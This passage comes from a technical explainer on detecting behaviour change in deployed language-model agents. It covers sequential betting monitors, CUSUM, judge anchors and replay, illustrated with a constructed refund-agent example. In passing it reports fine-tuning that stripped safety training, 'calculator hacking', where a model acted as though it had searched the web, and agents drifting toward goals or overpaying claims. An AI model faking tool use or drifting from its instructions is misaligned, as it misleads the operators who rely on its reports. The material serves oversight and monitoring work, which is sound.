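Shin and colleagues warn that the guaranteed run length can be far too cautious for CUSUM. In the constructed case, the actual average is about 20 million conversations. They recommend using the total instead, which always raises the alarm at least as soon at the same threshold. Here it does so after about 800 conversations. A team that is certain of its 2% baseline could also keep CUSUM and lower the threshold to about 6.2. False alarms would then be about 100,000 conversations apart, and the delay would fall to about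 700 conversations.

Betting also helps when nobody knows how large the change will be. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the shop can run one for a rise to 3%, one for 4% and one for 8%, and set the alarm on their average. Detecting a doubling then takes, at worst, about 140 more conversations than it would using only the detector set for the correct rise. To detect falls too, the shop has to include a detector that bets on a fall.

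### When the old version still runs

A provider may announce a new model while the old one is still available. The operator can then compare the two directly instead of waiting for real traffic to reveal a difference. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a betting test for this situation:

1. Send the same prompt to both versions and score each answer between 0 and 1.
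2. Let a small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, bet on how the two scores will differ.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 plus the network's value for the old version's score, minus its value for the new version's score, and divide by exp(ε).
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise retrain the network on the enlarged data and continue.

The tolerance ε sets how much change the operator accepts. At zero, the test checks for any difference in the distribution of scores, even one that leaves the average unchanged. A larger ε reduces the return on every bet, so only differences above the tolerance produce a gain in the long run.

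To test the method, the team fine-tuned three small open models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) to remove their safety training. They saved each model at ten stages of fine-tuning and scored the answers for toxicity. With ε at zero, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered stages of Llama 3 within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

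Choosing the tolerance requires a separate measurement. In one case the team set ε at 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The team had also fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, and all five had become more toxic. The test detected all of them with this tolerance. As ε approached a version's measured distance, the test detected that version less often, as it should. At two settings, though, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs for a change within the tolerance. That rate is above the 5% limit, but with so few runs it could be due to chance.

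Because both versions answer the same prompts, a change in customers cannot cause the alarm. But the operator must still have access to the old version, or have stored its answers to a fixed set of prompts before the provider withdrew it. The test is also not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase sets off.

### When there is only one stream

Most operators have a single stream of conversations, with no second version to run beside it, and may not know which behavior to score. For this case, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, designed a betting method that keeps updating its estimate of what has changed. Before each new text arrives, the method bets on a feature predicted to be more common after the change. The return on the bet is the value of that feature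 in the new text minus its average in a calibration set, a fixed sample of texts from before the change. Because this average is an estimate, the limit on false alarms holds exactly only as the calibration set grows, though 30 texts were enough in the team's tests.

One version of the gambler uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts. The team compared both versions, and an average of the two, with monitors that track the same feature throughout.

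On a stream of restaurant reviews, the team raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The version that asks questions detected the change first, and it arrived at questions about ambiance without being given the topic. A fixed monitor that measured similarity to a description of ambiance was slower, even though the team had supplied the right topic, possibly because a description in words doesn't reliably show where the relevant texts lie among the embeddings.

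The second text stream was more like a real deployment log. It held clinical notes that an AI system had drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, and doctors' edits to them, from 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive gamblers detected the change faster than the fixed monitors. This time embeddings did better than questions, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions still showed that doctors did less restructuring and cut less unnecessary material after the update, which matched what the doctors reported.

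These were large changes in common features, and a calibration set of 30 would not work for the shop's rare violations. There is a 55% chance that 30 baseline conversations contain no violations, which would make the estimated baseline rate zero. The bet would then win money on each violation and lose none on clean conversations, so false alarms would come sooner than the threshold is meant to allow. The method is better suited to finding behaviors missing from the list, which the shop can then score and test on fresh data.

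### Slow drift and the choice of baseline

Suppose the violation rate instead rises gradually, by 0.1 percentage points a month, reaching 4% after 20 months. If the shop compares each month with the one before, the difference is only 0.1 points, while chance alone typically produces differences of about 0.3. The monthly test would raise an alarm hardly more often than if nothing had changed. This rolling baseline hides the drift because each slightly worse month becomes the standard for the next. Compared with the original March figures, the rate is one point higher after ten months, more than three times the typical chance difference. A CUSUM with its baseline fixed at 2% would most likely have raised an alarm by then.

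A fixed baseline has the opposite problem of flagging legitimate changes. If the shop rewrites its refund policy in June, every later month will differ from March. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found both problems in simulated groups of agents that learn from one another, where fixed limits repeatedly flagged ordinary learning and rolling limits missed an agent that gradually turned hostile. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

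The shop can reduce the problem by using both kinds of baseline. The rolling baseline will catch sudden changes, and the fixed one will catch slow changes. The shop should replace the fixed baseline only after a deliberate, recorded change, never just because the old one keeps causing alarms. Even then it should keep the old figures, because a series of small approved changes could add up to a large one that nobody approved. A lasting rise against a fixed baseline does not prove a steady push in one direction, since a rate that wanders at random can also end up far from where it began.

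### Watching many scores at once

A shop that tracks 20 behaviors across five kinds of task has 100 scores. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit equally among their e-processes, which raises each alarm threshold from 20 dollars to 2,000. Li uses this rule for scores divided by topic. Because winnings multiply after a real change, the extra factor of 100 delays the alarm by only about 580 conversations. The correction is valid even if the scores are related. For e-detectors, the shop can instead set one alarm on the average of all 100, which can also respond to moderate rises in several scores at once.

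Pooling everything into one score avoids the correction but can hide a local change. Suppose one kind of request makes up 5% of traffic and only its violation rate doubles. The overall rate rises from 2% to 2.1%, well below the 2.9% at which the pooled CUSUM begins to climb. Li found the same in an experiment where quality dropped on a single topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected the mild version of this drop, but a pooled monitor never did, even when an expensive judge scored 30% of the items.

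Even with separate scores, a change that affects only rare requests takes a long time to detect. With the correction for 100 scores, CUSUM would need about 2,000 conversations of the affected kind, which would take the shop eight months to collect. It makes sense to list only the behaviors and kinds of task that matter, because each one added slows the detection of changes in all the others.

The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tracks the text of an agent's steps, the uncertainty of its word choices, and its actions. It runs a separate CUSUM for each and uses the highest, because averaging them would dilute a shift that appears in only one.

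### When records depend on one another

The gambler's game is fair only if the chance of a violation is at most 2% at every step, whatever has happened so far. Repeated mistakes within a session can easily break this condition. If each turn is scored separately, nine violations in a row multiply the gambler's wealth by 512, well above the alarm threshold of 20. The same nine violations add 6.2 to CUSUM, so two such sessions close together would push it past its threshold of 11.5.

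In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a betting monitor, designed to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, to a system that corrects forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, weather and traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial scores that met the method's assumptions, but in all 135 runs on real data that nobody had tampered with. E-detectors also raised alarms in all 135, even at a threshold of 100,000.

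Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes, since the paper does not claim that the real data were stable. But the whole system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. Each forecast covered 96 steps and overlapped almost entirely with the next, a stronger dependence than most conversation logs would have. The result is therefore a warning about the assumption, but it does not estimate how often a shop's monitor would fail.

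The simplest precaution is to give each session one score, such as whether it contained any violation, and to estimate a new baseline rate for sessions. Xie, Zou and colleagues also describe a CUSUM for dependent data, which calculates the probability of each observation given all earlier ones. This method requires a model of the dependence, which few operators have.

Whatever the method, Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor, as deployed, on data that contains no change. The shop can run its alarm over the baseline log in the original order. One month of data cannot confirm that false alarms are 20 months apart, but several alarms within that month would show that something is wrong. The shop should repeat this check for each agent it deploys. Dubey set a threshold on an agent built on one model, then applied it to an agent built on another model with the same tasks and tools. The threshold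 raised false alarms on 75% of the second agent's healthy runs.

### After the alarm

The alarm comes later than the change, so the shop also needs to estimate when the change happened. With CUSUM, a natural estimate is the last time the sum was zero. After an alarm, Farran instead compares every possible starting point and picks the one where the data before and after it differ most. The shop can use either estimate to decide which conversations to compare.

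Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration, human review and suspending a feature. Automating such a response is risky while the cause of the alarm is unknown. In Han and Qu's system, each alarm made the forecasts adapt faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms raised the peak error to about 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. A safer first step is to save the logs, settings and versions from before and after the estimated change point.

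The shop's CUSUM receives only a one or a zero for each conversation, so its alarm shows that the violation rate has risen but not why.

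## Ruling out changed inputs and a changed judge

Before the shop looks for a fault in the agent, it should check whether the inputs or the judge has changed. Starting with the inputs is easier, since the log may already contain all the data needed for the first check.

### Splitting the rise

Suppose the shop's system does two kinds of work. In simple chats it answers questions about matters such as delivery times, and in agent tasks it uses tools to change orders or pay refunds. In the baseline month, simple chats make up 80% of conversations, and 1% of them contain a violation. Agent tasks make up the other 20%, and 6% of those contain one. The logged average is

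0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.0%

Some months later, half of the conversations are simple chats and half are agent tasks. The violation rate on simple chats is still 1%, but on agent tasks it has reached 9%:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.0%

(These figures are constructed, as are all later ones about the shop.)

The analyst can divide the 3-point rise between the mix and the behavior by changing one at a time, but the split depends on which changes first. Changing the mix first, with the old violation rates, gives an average of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%, so the mix accounts for 1.5 points and behavior for the other 1.5. Changing the behavior first, with the old mix, gives an average of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9% = 2.6%, so behavior accounts for only 0.6 points and the mix for 2.4.

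The changed behavior adds 1.5 points to violations in today's traffic and would have added 0.6 points in the baseline traffic. The shop needs the 1.5-point figure to measure the current damage. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be changed. Here that would assign 1.95 points to the mix and 1.05 to behavior. The 1.05 points are the effect of the behavior change on traffic with 35% agent tasks, a mix that the shop had in neither month.

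The shop should report the uncertainty in the split, along with the rates for each kind of work, which don't depend on any weighting. With 5,000 conversations a month, the agent tasks went from 60 violations in 1,000 to 225 in 2,500, and the 95% interval for the effect of behavior on today's traffic runs from about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

Even this rise may not be a change in behavior, because the mix of tasks may have changed within one kind of work. Suppose the agent has always broken its instruction in 4% of short tasks and 14% of long ones. If 20% of agent tasks were long in the baseline month, the rate was 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%. If half are long now, the rate is 9%, and the whole rise would come from the inputs.

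### Reweighting to comparable inputs

An analyst who can't name every relevant kind of input in advance can use a classifier to measure how similar the inputs from the two periods are. Cai and colleagues train one to predict, from the input alone, which period it came from. If the training data contain equally many inputs from each period, an input with an estimated probability of 50% is equally typical of both. The analyst then weights each baseline input by the estimated probability that it came from the later period, and each later input by the estimated probability that it came from the baseline period. Inputs common in both periods get the most influence, and no weight exceeds one.

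In the constructed case, this gives both periods the same mix of about 68% simple chats and 32% agent tasks. The violation rate on that shared mix rises by 0.95 points. The other two points of the increase come from the difference between each month's real mix and the shared one, with about 0.6 from the baseline month and 1.5 from the later month. Using the shared mix is also a choice of weights, so the 0.95-point estimate falls between the earlier estimates of 0.6 and 1.5.

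The analyst can instead reweight the baseline to match the later traffic's mix of simple chats and agent tasks. Each simple chat then counts 0.625 times and each agent task 2.5 times, and the baseline average becomes 3.5%, the figure from the first split. Unequal weights reduce precision, so these 5,000 conversations give about the same precision as 3,200 unweighted ones. If agent tasks had made up just 2% of the baseline, each would count 25 times, and the precision would be that of about 390 unweighted conversations.

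Reweighting corrects only for differences that the classifier can detect. If long tasks begin with the same words as short ones, a growing share of long tasks will still look like a change in behavior. Including features that the agent affects can cause the opposite error. For example, if the agent starts giving confusing replies, its sessions will get longer. Matching them with baseline sessions that were long because the problems were hard would hide the fault. The classifier should therefore use only what was known before the agent's first reply, such as the opening message and the value of the order.

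An average over shared inputs may also hide a large change in one group of customers. Singh and colleagues search for such groups after asking an expert in the field to set the smallest group size and the smallest change worth reporting.

### A monitor that allows for changed inputs

Reweighting after an alarm does nothing to prevent the next needless one. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build the weights into the monitor itself. Their method, a weighted conformal test martingale, works as follows:

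1. Score each new case by how unusual it is, for example by the size of a model's error.
2. Find the share of calibration cases, from before any change, that have a higher score. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Bet that the shares will not be spread evenly. The winnings form an e-process.
4. When the inputs start to change, estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and weight the calibration cases accordingly.

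An unweighted monitor at the shop would treat any error rate above 2.0% as evidence of a change. With correct weights, the expected rate rises to 3.5% once half the traffic is agent tasks, so the new mix alone would not trigger an alarm. But the shop would have to score the size of each error, because the method ranks scores, and scores of only 0 or 1 give it too little to rank.

The weights are estimates, so an alarm could mean that outcomes no longer depend on inputs in the same way as before or that the weights are wrong. To help tell which, Prinster and colleagues run a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. They also use it to decide when to start the weighting.

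| Main monitor | Input monitor | Interpretation in *WATCH* |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Change detected | Inputs changed mildly, and the weights corrected for it |
| Alarm | No change detected | The relation between inputs and outcomes changed |
| Alarm | Change detected | Inputs changed too much for the weights to correct |

The shop can't safely rely on the table's last row. In the constructed case, the input mix and the behavior both changed, so both monitors could react, and the shop would wrongly conclude from the table that only the inputs had changed. When both monitors react, the shop still needs to compare behavior directly on similar inputs.

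In an experiment on survey data about medical spending, the team introduced a harmless change in the inputs after 500 of 3,000 cases. This set off a needless alarm in the unweighted monitor but not in the weighted one. With photographs, the weighted monitor raised no alarm over slight changes in brightness but did when most images were badly distorted. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed in the medical data, the weighted monitor took 116 cases on average to detect it. An earlier betting method that tracks errors directly, with the same limit on false alarms, took 537.

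The models in these tests were small neural networks working on tables and images, and Prinster and colleagues leave language models and agents to future work. The false-alarm limit also assumes that cases are independent, but turns within one conversation are not. The first four versions of the paper omitted a condition that the general theorem needs. The fifth version adds this condition, which the main test already met.

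### Replaying stored inputs

If the old version of the system still runs, the shop should replay stored inputs from both months through both versions and have one judge score all the results together. In the constructed case, it would find:

| | Baseline inputs | Later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| New version | 2.6% | 5.0% |

The shop can compare the rows to measure the effect of the new version and the columns to measure the effect of the new inputs. This gives both of the earlier splits without sorting conversations into kinds or estimating weights. Each input also has a pair of outcomes, one from each version, so the shop can count the flips in each direction.

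The live log is a poor substitute for this comparison, even when the date of an update is known. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Part of this variation may come from edits to the system prompt, which the analysis could not separate from changes in the traffic.

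The same team used replay to predict how often a new model would misbehave. They cut each stored conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Many predictions were close, but the team greatly underestimated "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

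To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and inputs were the same, so any gap between the replayed rate and the live rate had to come from the replay setup. The setup caused the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replays used different sampling software from the live product, and they have since corrected this.

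The shop should run this check before it trusts any replay. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026), three replays of 52 stored photographs produced identical output, and all 32 live results that could be matched to a photograph agreed with their replays. The prescription reader is deterministic, so its outputs can be compared character by character. The refund agent words its answers differently on each run, so the shop has to compare violation rates instead.

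Tools make replay harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording model outputs, clock readings, random choices and calls to outside services as they happen, because none of them reliably repeats. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay, in which a new model receives the recorded tool results, and a "live" replay, which queries the real systems again. The inputs can change in a live replay, since an order that was open in March may be closed by now. A mock replay keeps them fixed, but only until the new model makes a call that the old one never made, because the log contains no result for that call.

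Williams and colleagues filled that gap with another language model that invented plausible tool results. For coding sessions, this simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services. The researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending and asked which was real. When the simulator had all these aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it did so 11.6% of the time. The simulator and the judge were both built on GPT-5.4, though, so they may miss the same errors.

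### Inputs with no counterpart in the baseline

Suppose the shop starts to accept photographs of damaged goods. Claims with photographs make up 10% of the later traffic and have a violation rate of 14%, while the rest has a rate of 4%, so the average is again 5.0%. If the old agent would have handled all the photograph claims correctly, the new agent raises the average by 1.4 points compared with the old one. If the old agent would have broken its instruction in half of them, the new agent lowers the average by 3.6 points. Reweighting can't narrow this range, because the baseline contains no such claims to reweight.

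The shop should therefore report the photograph claims separately, with their share of traffic, their violation rate, and the 1.4 points they contribute to the average. The comparison with the baseline then covers only the other 90% of traffic. If the old version still runs and can read photographs, replaying the claims through it would show how it handles them. Otherwise, the claims need a new baseline that starts now.

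A classifier can help find new inputs, because it will assign them to the later period with near certainty. Cai and colleagues describe a cutoff that drops any input far more typical of one period than the other, though they note that the choice of cutoff is arbitrary. A trivial change may also mislead the classifier. If the shop adds a greeting to its contact form, the classifier will use the greeting to assign every later message to the later period, and all of them will seem new. Someone should remove such text first and then read a sample of the messages the classifier marks as new. The question-writing monitor of Zhou and colleagues, applied to customers' messages alone, might also describe what is new about them.

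### When the system changes its own inputs

A change in inputs doesn't always rule out a change in the agent. If the agent starts to overpay claims and customers hear about it, more of them will file. Claims will then make up a larger share of the agent's tasks, and any of the methods above will count that as a change in inputs, even though the agent caused it.

A December 2023 experiment shows how quickly people adapt their prompts to a model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture with an image generator in at least ten attempts. Participants were randomly assigned DALL-E 2 or a version of the newer DALL-E 3, without being told which. Those who used DALL-E 3 without automatic prompt rewriting came closer to the target than DALL-E 2 users. They also wrote prompts that were 24%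 longer, and the difference in length grew over successive attempts.

The team then replayed the prompts through both models. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 produced 51% of the total gain when run on DALL-E 3, so about half of the gain came from the model and the rest from better prompts. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 improved DALL-E 2's pictures by only about 12% of the total gain, which could be chance. This second measure would attribute 88% of the gain to the model. The longer prompts helped only a model that could follow them. These models are old and the task was unusual, so the percentages won't carry over to a refund agent, but the agent's customers can learn from its answers in the same way.

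The order of the two changes is some evidence of whether the agent's new behavior caused the growth in the share of agent tasks. If the share began to grow before the violation rate on those tasks did, the new behavior can't have started the growth. If the share grew afterwards, the shop could look at first-time customers, who can't have learned from the agent's replies directly, though they may have heard about them.

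Replay misses this kind of adaptation because the stored customer replies were responses to the old version. A stored conversation also puts the old version's replies in the new version's context, which could make a healthy new version look faulty. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that recent models often drifted when given the history of an agent that had drifted. Replaying some conversations from the opening message alone avoids this problem.

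### Anchors for the judge

If the shop has kept the text of its baseline conversations, it can use the current judge to score them again. Suppose they scored 2% originally and score 4% now. If that gap is larger than the usual noise between two scorings, the judge must have changed, because the conversations are the same. This check doesn't show which score is closer to the one a person would give.

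Li turns the check into a permanent monitor. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, the anchors, and these labels never change. In Li's main setup there are 200 anchors. After every fifth position in the stream, the current judge scores one of them, picked at random, and the monitor records the gap between the judge's score and the human label. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is

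*g* = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

so that perfect agreement gives 0.5. The original judge's average gap over all the anchors serves as the baseline, which allows for a judge that was always somewhat stricter than people.

A second e-process, separate from the one that watches the system, bets that the gap has moved. For each quality that the judge grades, one bet is on higher scores and another on lower ones. Suppose the baseline gap is 0.5 and a stricter judge now marks every anchor a quarter of a point too low. Each gap is then 0.375, and a bet with a stake of 1 multiplies the money by 1 + (0.5 − 0.375) = 1.125. With five qualities and a 10% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 100 times the starting amount. The bet would reach it after 40 anchors, or 200 positions in the stream. (The figures for the gap and the stake are constructed.)

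Only a change in the judge can change the anchors' scores, because everything else about the anchors is fixed. If the agent starts to overpay, the scores of new conversations change but the anchors' scores do not, since the agent never answers the anchors again. A stricter judge changes both sets of scores. An alarm on the anchors therefore indicates that the judge has changed, unless it is one of the false alarms the test allows.

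The converse is less certain. A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new conversations, and the main alarm may go off before enough anchors have been scored. Li therefore waits for a set number of items after a main alarm, the guard window, before blaming the system:

| Main alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | No, or only after the guard window has ended | System |
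| Yes | Earlier, or within the guard window | Judge |

A guard window of 300 conversations would add about two days at the shop's rate of 167 conversations a day. A longer window delays a correct finding that the system changed, but it doesn't weaken the limit on false findings that the judge changed.

### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on ratings of assistant answers (HelpSteer2) and of summaries (TL;DR). Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. Li ran 60 streams per condition. In one judge change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which graded slightly more leniently. In another, Li kept the same model but told it to grade more strictly.

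| What changed | Verdict counted as correct | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| System only | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Judge: new version | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge: strict prompt | Judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Judge: strict prompt, and system | Judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

Li emphasizes that the method detected the new version of the judge in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs and never attributed the change to the system. But the main alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them, so this change could hardly have caused a false verdict against the system. Detection took a median of 498 items, or about three days of the shop's traffic. With only 50 anchors, scored at every twentieth position, the method detected the new version in 4 of 60 runs.

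The strict prompt is the harder test because it pushes the main alarm toward a false verdict. With a guard window of 300, Li counts 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs as correct. In half of these runs the system had also become worse, and a verdict of "judge" counts as correct there only by Li's own rule. When only the judge had changed, the method was right in 57 of 60 runs. A window of 50 would have raised false verdicts against the system from 10 to 29 of the 120 runs. For the summaries, Li reports 240 of 240 correct in the text, but the results table covers only 120 runs.

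The anchors have to register a change in the judge faster than the monitor does. In a test with an artificially strict judge and a guard window of 50, Li used 50 anchors at every twentieth position. The verdict wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs. Those streams raised an alarm, so a team with too few anchors would get a confident wrong verdict rather than no verdict.

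The e-process raised false alarms on only 3% of unchanged streams. Li also ran the rolling-window test mentioned earlier on the same anchor scores, and it raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams for HelpSteer2 and 67% for TL;DR. When a real change occurred at item 300, 16 of its 60 HelpSteer2 alarms came before the change. Page–Hinkley, a classical relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% after Li tuned it on unchanged streams, but it detected the new judge version in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs.

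The full method costs roughly two thirds as much as having the expensive judge score everything. A cheaper setup costs about a fifth as much but misses most declines in the system.

### What an anchor alarm leaves open

When both alarms go off, Li deliberately attributes them to a changed judge, because such a change makes the main alarm untrustworthy. The system may still have become worse. By the same rule, an anchor alarm from January would override a main alarm in June if nobody had reset the monitor. After this verdict, the shop should repeat the comparison by having one judge score stored conversations from both periods and checking whether the rise is still there.

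The anchor monitor tracks an average over all topics, so it can easily miss a judge that has changed only on disputes. It can also miss changes that cancel out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* found this when Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as a judge of research proposals. The new judge was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the average across all proposals barely moved.

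The size of a shift on the anchors may not match its size in the log either. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.11 on the wider pool. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the anchors understated the shift, which was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. An anchor alarm is therefore good evidence that the judge has changed but poor evidence of how much. To measure that, the shop needs to score a sample of its own conversations with both judges.

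*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends a check of about 200 calls before switching to a new judge. It advises rejecting the new judge if it gives nearly everything the same score, rescoring the old items if it ranks items differently, and adjusting the scores if only their general level has moved. For the two GPT judges, adjustment reduced disagreement about which proposals passed only from 33% to 19%, so rescoring the stored text is safer if it is still available.

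Because violations are rare, 200 randomly chosen anchors would include only about four, too few to show that a judge has stopped recognizing them, so the shop should add known violations. A rise in false flags is also hard to detect. If the judge's false flags rise from 1% to 3% of clean conversations, the shop's logged rate roughly doubles, but the number of flags among 200 clean anchors rises only from two to six. A judge as consistent as Kaplan's classifier would change about three of 200 labels on a second scoring even if it had not changed. Borderline cases would reveal a change in the judge sooner, but they would also exaggerate its size.

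Human labels can go out of date too. If the shop rewrites its refund policy and updates the judge's prompt to match, the anchors will set off an alarm because their labels still follow the old policy. Someone then has to relabel the anchors and measure a new baseline gap before the monitor is useful again.

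## Testing whether the changed outcomes lean one way

Once the shop has ruled out its inputs and its judge as causes, it knows that the agent behaves differently but not in which direction. Some tests that detect a change, such as the betting test of Richter and colleagues, cannot show its direction. To find out whether the changes lean one way, the shop has to compare outcomes pair by pair and count how many moved in each direction.

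### Signed flips

Suppose the shop replays 1,000 stored refund requests through the March version and the current one, and 80 of them now get a different amount. (This case is constructed, as are all later figures about the shop.) If the two versions behaved alike, each changed amount would be as likely to go up as down. With *u* for the number that went up and *d* for the number that went down, the test is

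z = (*u* − *d*) / √(*u* + *d*)

Suppose the agent changed its decision on 80 of 1,000 requests. If 60 went up and 20 went down, z is 40/√80, or about 4.5, and chance produces a split at least that uneven about once in 100,000 comparisons. If 42 went up and 38 went down, z is about 0.4, and chance produces a split at least that uneven about three times in four. The agent changed its decision on 8% of requests in both cases, but only the first case shows a lean. The 920 unchanged requests don't enter the formula.

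The statistician Quinn McNemar published this test in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact form of it to check whether more efficient ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. The researchers gave 25,282 benchmark questions to Llama 3.1 8B and to several quantized versions, which do some or all of their arithmetic with fewer bits per number. Two of the 8-bit versions flipped between right and wrong on almost the same share of questions, 8.7% and 9.0%. Gains and losses nearly balanced in the first, while in the second about 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and about 1,040 from wrong to right. Chance would produce a gap that large about twice in 100,000 comparisons.

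*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) had proposed the share of flips as a measure of damage from compression. This share is useful for detecting that behavior has changed, but it doesn't show in which direction, and in practice it is never zero. Kübler and colleagues found flips on 1.3% of questions when they reran the same model, and on up to 2.8% when they changed the hardware or the serving software.

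Background flips of this kind make a lean look weaker than it is. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, runs each version twice to measure how often it disagrees with itself, then subtracts that from the disagreement between versions. When Ning enlarged the document collection behind a question-answering system, the remaining disagreement was 10.25 percentage points, while accuracy changed by only 1.5. If the shop's March version disagrees with itself on 30 of 1,000 requests, roughly 30 of the 80 changes are noise and should split about evenly. That leaves about 45 changes up and 5 down, a stronger lean than the observed 60 to 20.

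The shop must choose the requests it replays without regard to their outcomes, so it should draw them at random and run both versions on them afresh. If it replays only the conversations that set off the alarm, the March version will seem better even if nothing has changed, because some of those violations were bad luck and will not recur. It should also count sessions rather than turns, for the reason given earlier.

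Counting increases and decreases doesn't account for their size. If the 42 increases average $20 and the 38 decreases average $2, the agent is giving away more money, even though increases only slightly outnumber decreases. To test the amounts, the shop can randomly swap the labels "March" and "current" within each session, recalculate the average change, and repeat this several thousand times. The spread of the results shows how large an average change can arise by chance when there is no systematic difference between March and current.

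### Counting answers and not grades

Signed flips between right and wrong show whether a system has become worse, but not whether its errors favor one decision over another. An agent that follows its instructions in 98% of cases has few mistakes to correct, so under random degradation almost all its flips will be from right to wrong, and z will be large even without directional drift. To test for directional drift, the shop has to base the sign on the decision itself, as it did when it scored refunds +1 or −1.

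The 2023 test of GPT-4 on prime numbers shows how much depends on this choice. Combining the figures for primes alone from Scientific American with the accuracy on the mixed set gives the number of correct answers of each kind:

| | Primes correct, of 500 | Composites correct, of 500 | Answered "prime", of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March version | 488 | 352 | 636 |
| June version | 12 | 499 | 13 |

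Almost all of the change in the June version was a shift toward answering "composite". At least 623 numbers moved from "prime" to "composite", and at most 13 can have moved the other way. Grading the answers only as right or wrong hides this shift, because the June version got 476 fewer primes right and 147 more composites right, which looks like a decline with some compensation.

Chen and colleagues also found a likely trigger. The prompt told the model to think step by step, and the March version did, in answers that averaged 638 characters. The June version's answers averaged four characters. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference in June. In a second task, the model counted the "happy numbers" in a short interval (numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits). Accuracy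 fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, when the model nearly always answered 0 or 1.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also found the steps missing in June, but they thought this mattered little because the March version had only listed possible divisors without testing them. They argue that a model acquires its capabilities in the long first stage of training, and that later fine-tuning changes which of them it displays. They made a similar objection to the study's coding test, which counted a program as a failure if the model added any text around it.

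The happy-number result is harder to explain as a switched default, because the March version could not have scored 83.6% by always giving the same answer. A system can also become less reliable and start to lean at the same time. If it stops working through a problem, it becomes less reliable, and if it then defaults to one answer, it also leans.

Aggregate scores can also hide changes in newer models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. In all nine comparisons, some questions became reliably easier for the newer model and others reliably harder. When they shuffled the version labels, they found practically no reliable changes, so the movement in both directions is not just noise. Whether a model repeats the same wrong answer or varies is a separate measurement, called error-incoherence. On a test of following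 instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking but only 0.04 points below it when the marking forgave surface formatting, so almost all of the decline came from a lean toward formatting errors.

### Why a failing system can also lean

The shop should expect an even split if nothing has changed, but not if the system is breaking down. A damaged agent may cut its answers short, refuse more requests or default to one answer, and each of these pushes outcomes one way.

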